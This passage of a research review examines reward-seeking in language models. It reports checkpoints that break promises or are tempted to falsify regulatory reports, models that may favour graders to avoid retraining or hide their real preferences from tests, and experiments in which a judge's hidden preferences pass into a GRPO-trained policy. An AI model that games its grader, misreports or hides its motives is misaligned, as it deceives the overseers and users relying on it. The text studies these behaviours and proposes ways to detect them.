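The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading about a ruthless grader, so those documents did not teach it to lie. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the checkpoint keep its word. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that tempted it to falsify regulatory reports.

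### Other explanations and criticisms

The gap might have grown because the later checkpoints recalled the documents more often while working. The documents did come up more often in their reasoning. To test this explanation, the researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But the test is weak because this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten tasks.

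Another possibility is that some documents became more believable than others. An automatic grader that checks for single quotation marks is easier to imagine than a company's leadership with a strict policy about them, and this difference might seem larger to a model with more experience of graders. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every party, with no clear advantage for the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much it absorbs from training on it.

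In their reasoning on the four original coding tasks, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, which hardly ever came up. If a model remembers only that the grader likes single quotation marks, it may not notice any conflict, and may assume that users like them too. The two-copy design was meant to exclude this possibility. In that case, a gap would still show that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but not that the model knowingly put the grader ahead of everyone else.

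A simpler version of the test, which states the conflicting preferences in the prompt, did not reproduce the trend. Both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not consistently favour it more. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models increasingly recognise such prompts as tests. In one condition, adding a short tag that hinted at a hidden task changed GPT-5.5's gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership from +19 points to −9. This supports their explanation, but they also distrust the prompt version partly because it did not show the increase they expected. The two methods disagree, which is a reason for some caution about both.

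Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. The gap can't distinguish all of them. For example, a model might follow its grader to avoid being retrained, which Højmark and colleagues also count as reward-seeking.

A reader discussing the paper online asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust such documents. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models might notice the implanted beliefs and hide their real preferences. They searched about 80,000 answers for doubts about the documents and found only one clear case, but the search couldn't detect doubts that the models didn't express.

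*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that other ways of instilling beliefs may work better than this method. For example, it suggests writing the opening of the model's reasoning, in which the model recalls both parties' preferences, and letting the model continue.

### Adding the test to a planted-preference experiment

The following test is a proposal that none of these studies carried out. In its simplest form, the experimenters finish training the cautious adviser, use documents to teach it that graders of financial advice now prefer bold options, and repeat the finance probes. If the adviser still recommends caution as often as before, its caution probably doesn't depend on the grader's approval. If it becomes bolder, it may be reward-seeking, but it may also have concluded that bold advice is better for users, or the extra training may have weakened its caution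 regardless of the documents' content.

Two copies would help to separate these explanations. One would read that graders favour caution and users favour boldness, and the other would read the reverse. The experimenters would do the same with the neutral adviser, because even a policy with no planted preference may care what graders like. These invented results show how often each copy might recommend caution:

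| Policy | Grader favours caution, users boldness | Grader favours boldness, users caution | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 36% | 4 | 38% |
| Planted, preference adopted | 57% | 55% | 2 | 56% |
| Planted, reward-seeking | 62% | 14% | 48 | 38% |
| Planted, some of each | 66% | 46% | 20 | 56% |

The gap measures how much the policy's advice depends on what it believes graders like. The average measures how cautious it is when those beliefs point equally in both directions. In the last row, planting added 16 points to the gap and 18 points to the average, so the policy seems to have acquired some interest in the grader's approval and some caution of its own. This division is approximate, particularly when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

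A small gap doesn't show that the adviser is cautious in general. One with only a narrow habit of recommending savings accounts would also ignore the documents, so the experimenters would still need to test the adviser on other subjects and tasks.

The policy trained to favour boldness would provide another check. If training against a reward model with any planted preference makes a policy pursue the grader's approval more, the gap should grow for both the cautious and bold advisers. An adopted preference should instead move their averages in opposite directions.

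Teaching the beliefs could itself weaken the planted preference. The three models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a particular party acted in that party's favour in 67–72% of test cases before they were trained on the documents, and in 37–46% afterwards. If both copies of the cautious adviser became less cautious, this kind of weakening would be a likely cause. Training a third copy on the same quantity of documents about an unrelated topic would show how much caution is lost to extra training alone.

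The experimenters should also ask each copy directly what graders and users prefer, and check whether it mentions those preferences when it answers finance questions. A copy that never learned the new belief would stay cautious whatever its motives. Even a copy that learned it may not connect the graders in the documents with whatever scored its own answers, particularly if it is a small model that has seen no text about its training.

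A gap near zero means little unless the same documents produce a clear gap in a policy known to be reward-seeking. The experimenters could train such a policy by fine-tuning the adviser to follow whatever preferences it is told graders of financial advice have, using preferences unrelated to caution. If that policy doesn't respond to the documents either, the documents need revising. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times before the results were reliable.

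The full test would need four more training runs for each seed pair of planted and neutral policies, or 80 runs for 20 pairs. The experimenters could first announce the grader's new preference in the prompt, and attribute the same preference to physicists as a control. This would take no further training and could show whether the full test is worth running. They might then train document copies for only a few pairs, and add more if the gaps vary widely between pairs.

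## Detecting transfer when the training text never mentions the preference

In the experiments with the finance adviser, the judge scored financial advice, so anyone who read the highest-scoring answers could have noticed how cautious they were. A judge's preference can also affect how it scores unrelated text. If the cautious judge scored only lists of numbers, reading them would not reveal the preference, and the experimenters would have to look for a change in the policy itself.

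In subliminal learning, one model acquires a trait from another through training text that has no apparent connection to the trait. For example, Tang and colleagues trained student models on number sequences, and the students came to prefer their teachers' favourite animals.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this transfer in 2025, but it does not occur reliably. When Morgulis and Hewitt tried prompted teachers on four models in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), only one model acquired the bias to a meaningful degree.

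In these experiments, the teacher generates the training text. Kim and Choi tested whether a trait can also pass to a policy that generates all of its own training text, while a judge only scores each piece. Magistrali and colleagues had already used labels to transfer preferences from judges that favored animals, but their policies learned from a fixed set of pairs in each round. Kim and Choi used GRPO, in which the policy keeps generating new text as it changes.

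### A judge that scores meaningless lists

Kim and Choi trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. In some runs the policy wrote lists of invented words, and in others it wrote lists of numbers such as 0.47. The task rules excluded the animals' names, and any list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group.

The judge was another copy of the policy's starting model. It got its favourite animal either from a system prompt, which told it that it loved elephants and thought about them constantly, or from fine-tuning on 400 examples. It wrote no verdict. Its score for a list was

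score = log p(list | request)

where p is the probability that the judge would have written that list itself. A list therefore scored well if it was typical of what an elephant-loving copy of the model would write. Training was ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty. It lasted 80 steps, with 256 lists per step in groups of eight.

Each seed pair consisted of two runs, for example one with a judge that preferred elephants and one with a judge that preferred tigers. Neither policy was exposed to the other's judge.

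### Calculating S from two runs

Here the preference margin B is the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", and S, as before, is half the difference between the two runs' changes in B.

In one version of the experiment, the Qwen policy wrote invented words for judges with system prompts. Averaged over the first eight seed pairs, B rose by 0.3117 with the elephant judge and 0.2631 with the tiger judge, which gives an S of 0.0243.

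Both policies shifted towards elephants, including the one whose judge had a preference for tigers. A researcher who had trained only that policy might have concluded that a judge's preference for tigers pushes the policy away from them. The two policies shifted by an average of 0.287, about twelve times S.

With this S, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the runs by a factor of about 1.05. Among the versions that Kim and Choi count as showing transfer, the average S was 0.035, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.07.

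### Where transfer appeared

Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 versions, one for each combination of two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They dropped two versions before training because the starting policy followed the list rules less than a third of the time. They ran 8 to 28 seed pairs for each of the other 46. Seventeen versions showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, all in the direction of the judge's preference. They also include an eighteenth, at 5.6%, because their criterion allowed up to 10%.

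Six of the 17 used only numbers, and these are the most striking cases because the rules allowed only digits, full stops, commas and spaces. Lists of invented words could more easily hint at the preference. In one version with warblers and slugs, 13–18% of Qwen's early lists contained words such as "squishy" and "gooey", and the judge with the slug preference favoured them. Leaving that version out did not change the conclusion for any other version.

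The exact count of 17 is less certain than the existence of the effect. The versions share models, questions and seed numbers, so their results are not independent. Ten versions remained significant at a 10% false-discovery rate after a correction that allows for any kind of dependence. Thirty-five versions had seed pairs beyond the first eight, and the average S in those extra pairs alone was positive for 27 of the 35. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if nothing transferred (p = 0.002).

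Individual seed pairs were far too noisy to show any of this. Within a single version, S could vary by 0.1 or more in either direction, which is several times the average effect.

### How a score for a list can change a preference

Kim and Choi's approximation for a single update, described earlier in words, can also be written as a formula. Let A(c) be the standardised score of list c, and let k(c) be how much the log-probability of that list rises when the policy moves towards preferring elephants. For a small step of size η,

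change in B ≈ η · Σ A(c) · k(c)

with the sum running over the lists in the batch. At the first step, both runs in a seed pair have the same policy and therefore the same k. Subtracting one run from the other leaves

change in S ≈ η · Σ d(c) · k(c)

where d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list c.

Suppose the batch has only four lists, with d equal to 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If k is 3, −1, 1 and −3, the products of d and k sum to 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1, and the elephant judge pushes its policy towards elephants. If k is 1, −2, −2 and 1, the sum is zero. The judges disagree just as much here, but the lists that the elephant judge favours are no more likely than the others to come from an elephant-loving policy.

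The formula suggests that transfer can fail at four stages. The judge must score the lists differently because of its preferred animal (emission). Those differences must favour lists that move the policy towards that animal (absorption). The effect must then build up over many updates (transfer) and finally appear in the policy's answers (behaviour).

Kim and Choi found emission in 45 of the 46 versions, where scores differed more between judges with different animals than between judges with the same animal but different prompts or fine-tuning seeds. The differences were about 40% larger for invented words and 10% larger for numbers. The judges of invented words tended to give higher scores to lists that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, the prompted judges differed in how highly they scored large numbers. These differences were unrelated to the sizes of the real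 animals, and the order of the animals was different in Llama and Qwen. Stronger emission was not associated with more transfer.

Absorption, the correlation between d and k across lists that the policy writes before training, was more informative. In the 35 versions for which eight judges per animal had scored the same lists, the average absorption correlated with S at 0.49, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in S. Because S is noisy, even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation of only about 0.74. There were large exceptions. The version with the highest absorption, 0.42, had an S of only 0.007 after 16 seed pairs, while one with an absorption of −0.11 showed transfer in the judge's direction.

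One reason for the exceptions is that k changes as the policy changes. Kim and Choi saved checkpoints from twelve seed pairs and recalculated the direction of the preference at each one. The formula then gave the right sign for the change in S in 59 of 60 intervals. This is good evidence for the account of how the preference builds up, but the calculation requires checkpoints from training, so it can't be used to forecast the result. The push over a whole run, calculated from the starting policy alone, matched the sign of the outcome in only 55 of 102 seed pairs.

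A shift in the margin rarely changed the policy's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve versions and compared how often each policy chose the judge's animal. In two versions the policies differed in the expected direction, by about 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points, but one of these versions had not met the criterion for transfer. In a third version, which had met it, the difference was about 1.3 points in the opposite direction. The evidence for all three differences is weak after correcting for the number of versions.

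The form of the animal's name seems to explain part of the gap between margin and choice. In the runs with Llama, number data and prompted judges, S was about three times as large for sloths and lemurs as for warblers and slugs, yet the choice changed only in the warbler policies. A direct answer usually starts with a capitalized singular noun. Training made "Warbler" more likely, but the probability of "Sloth" hardly changed and that of the lower-case form moved the other way. A finance probe that scores only one wording of "bonds" could be misleading for the same reason.

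### Removing the difference between the judges

The formula is an approximation, so Kim and Choi also tested the cause directly, by scaling the part of the reward that differed between the judges. During training, both judges scored every list. The reward was

r = c + α · s

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half of the run's own judge's score minus the other's. With α at 1, this is the original reward. With α at 0, it keeps everything the two judges have in common and removes everything that distinguishes them.

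The test covered two Llama versions with sloths and lemurs, using eight seed pairs each. Setting α to 0 lowered S by 0.107 with invented words and fine-tuned judges (p = 0.023), and by 0.084 with numbers and prompted judges (p = 0.031). The first drop exceeded the original effect of 0.073 because S ended slightly below zero, within the range of chance. In both cases, the policies moved nearly as far from their starting point as before and followed the list rules equally well.

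With α at 0, the two runs of a pair have identical rewards, so S should average zero however the preference transfers. The test therefore provides little evidence about the four stages. It does make a fault in the pairing or the probes unlikely, since such a fault would probably have produced a difference. When α was doubled, S rose to 0.118 in the first version and fell to 0.045 in the second, but neither change was distinguishable from noise.

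In a separate test, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order. This made no detectable difference to S in either version, so the ranking alone can transfer the preference.

### Whether the attitude transfers or only the topic

Most of a prompted judge's effect on the scores comes from the animal's name, whatever attitude the prompt states. Kim and Choi therefore retrained six versions with judges prompted to hate the animal, and again with judges given only neutral text about it. Transfer, meaning that the policy came to favour the animal, appeared in five of the six versions when the judges were prompted to love it, three when they were prompted to hate it and two when the text was neutral.

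Ordinary subliminal learning can also make a student more likely to name something as its favourite even when the teacher hated it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained Qwen models on number sequences from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for some traits. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

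In a stricter test, Kim and Choi used the same words for both judges, writing prompts such as "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and swapping only the verbs for the second judge. Emission fell to a fifth or less of its previous level. In two Llama versions with 24 seed pairs each, the combined S was 0.018, with a p-value of 0.057. Fine-tuned judges that differed only in their preference produced a combined S of −0.017 over 24 seed pairs, although the original judges had produced positive values on the same seeds.

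The main results show that giving a judge a favourite animal changes the policy, but the experiments did not establish transfer when only the preference differed and the words stayed the same. This is probably the study's most important limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a preference transfers. The prompted result is close enough to significance that more seed pairs might settle the question.

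### Judges built on other models

All the judges so far were copies of the policy's own starting model. Kim and Choi then had Qwen-based judges score the Llama policy and Llama-based judges score the Qwen policy. None of the 46 versions met the criterion. S averaged 0.002 across versions (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges built on the policy's own model.

They also tried judges with 8 billion parameters, one from each model family, on eight of the versions that had shown transfer. None of the 16 combinations met the criterion. The larger judge from the policy's own family did no better than the other, and the average S with it fell from 0.041 to −0.007.

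These judges still scored lists differently depending on their animal, and the policies still moved far from their starting points. But each judge's preference raised the scores of different lists. On the same set of lists, the animal's effect on another model's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with its effect on the original judge's scores. The judges agreed mainly in giving higher scores to the letters in their animal's name. With number lists, which contain no letters, almost no agreement remained.

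*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which fine-tunes students on a teacher's text, also finds substantially weaker transfer between different models than within the same model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects. Using a judge from another model family therefore seems a sensible precaution when the training text is as narrow as a list of numbers, but it may help less with finance questions, where two models are likely to share many associations.

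### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A preference for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would want to keep out of a model. They gave one judge a prompt saying that it loved being rude, and gave the paired judge the same prompt with "polite" in place of "rude". Two other pairs contrasted harsh with gentle and persuasive with neutral. The policies still wrote only lists of invented words or numbers, but Kim and Choi now calculated the preference margin from sentences in which the policy described its own manner.

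Each of the twelve versions had 40 seed pairs. The table gives the average S at step 80 divided by its standard deviation across seed pairs. Asterisks mark results that met the criterion for transfer.

| Judge's preference | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude over polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.57* |
| Harsh over gentle | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.95* | +0.62* |
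| Persuasive over neutral | +0.10 | +0.51* | +0.42* | −0.41* |

Four versions moved with the judge and two moved against it. These numbers measure how consistent the shift was across seed pairs, not how large it was. If S follows a normal distribution, the highest value, 0.95, means about 83 in 100 seed pairs would move with the judge. With 40 pairs, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a value of 0.44, so the null results for Llama do not rule out weaker effects.

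Both reversals occurred when Qwen wrote numbers. With the persuasive judge, the policy had moved in the judge's direction at steps 8 and 16 but was moving against it by step 64. With the rude judge and invented words, the shift met the criterion at step 32 but not at step 80. Stopping at a different step would have changed the count.

To see whether the traits reached behaviour, Kim and Choi measured how likely the policy was to give each complete answer to questions about its own style, and used those probabilities to infer which answer it would choose. In three Qwen versions, the inferred choice shifted toward the judge's traits by at most about one percentage point across 80 questions. In two other versions, it shifted away from them by up to 0.8 points. No one tested whether the policies were ruder to users, and a model that is slightly more likely to call itself harsh may not write harsher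 replies.

The design also leaves open whether the judge must like rudeness to produce the shift. The two judges' prompts differ in one adjective, so a judge that hated being rude might have produced a similar shift, as some of the judges that hated animals did.

### How serious the safety risk is

Kim and Choi conclude that standard GRPO poses a safety risk because a judge's incidental preferences can reach a policy without appearing in any instructions or training text. The animal experiments support the basic claim that a judge's scores can transmit its preferences, even when it is scoring meaningless lists. Before these experiments, a developer could reasonably have assumed that such scores contained information only about the lists.

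The size of the risk is much less clear. The average shift multiplied a ratio of probabilities by 1.07, and hardly any of it was visible in sampled answers. Both policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the effect seemed to depend on a judge built on the same model. Larger models might have richer associations between animals and numbers, or they might keep the two further apart, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

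Longer training would not necessarily make the effect larger. When Kim and Choi continued training one Llama version to step 160 at a constant learning rate, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end. The reported values may be somewhat low because the probes ran at reduced numerical precision. When Kim and Choi repeated the measurement at full precision for eight versions, S was 1.3 to 5 times larger.

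Another reason for caution is that the reward was more finely graded than usual. GRPO with a language model as judge is common, but the judge usually writes a grade or a verdict. Here, the reward was the judge's log-likelihood for the whole list, which reflects every small association in the model. The difference between the two judges' animals made up only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect, so two judges that wrote grades from 1 to 10 would usually give the same list the same grade. A small preference could still change the grade in a close case. The text verdicts that Magistrali and colleagues tried also gave weaker and less consistent results than likelihoods.

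Some training methods use likelihoods as rewards, so the experiment is not purely artificial. In Askin and colleagues' work, teacher models scored a student's text this way, token by token, and passed on much of their harmful behaviour. Kim and Choi's warning applies fairly directly to such methods. If a judge writes its verdicts instead, the experiment is a reason to check for transfer but does little to predict the result.

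### Testing a judge before training

Kim and Choi argue that developers could detect some of this risk before training starts. They would sample outputs from the policy and have the judge score them twice, once with a trait in its prompt and once with the opposite trait. They would measure emission to see whether the trait affects the scores, and absorption to see whether those scores would initially push the policy, and in which direction. They would also check whether the policy's starting answers leave room for change, because a small push is unlikely to alter a choice that is already one-sided.

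In the twelve versions with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, these measurements predicted transfer fairly well at first. The three versions with the lowest absorption, all with Llama, showed no transfer at any step. The other nine had begun to move in the predicted direction by step 8. Five of the twelve versions never met the criterion. If absorption were unrelated to transfer, the three with the lowest absorption would all be among those five only about 5% of the time.

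The forecasts became less useful as training went on. The correlation between absorption and the shift was 0.32 to 0.46 between steps 8 and 32 but only 0.14 at step 80. Absorption was clearly positive in both versions that ended up moving against their judges. The version with the highest absorption of the twelve, 0.41, never met the criterion.

A developer would also need a cut-off below which a judge counts as safe. An absorption of 0.1 separates the three Llama versions from the seven that showed transfer at some point. In the animal experiments, the same cut-off would have missed 8 of the 17 versions in which the preference transferred. Kim and Choi report that a classifier based on absorption classified 57% of the animal versions correctly, whereas predicting no transfer for every version would have been correct for 61%.

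Absorption seems more useful for choosing between fine-tuned judges that differ only in their seed. In the Llama experiments with numbers, Kim and Choi trained policies against eight such judges for each pair of animals. With elephants and tigers, a judge with an absorption of −0.41 produced an S of −0.093, and one with an absorption of 0.42 produced an S of 0.092. Across all 48 judge and animal-pair combinations, the correlation between absorption and S was 0.65. If a judge is strongly aligned with an unwanted trait, a developer could therefore try another seed. The effect of rewording a prompt was less predictable. In twelve comparisons between the most and least absorbing wordings of the same preference, the more absorbing one led to more transfer only three times.

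The check requires access to the judge's probabilities and the policy's weights, which the developer often has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. It also covers only the traits someone thinks to name. A developer could test a finance judge for caution, rudeness and a dozen other traits and still miss the one its scores are passing on to the policy.
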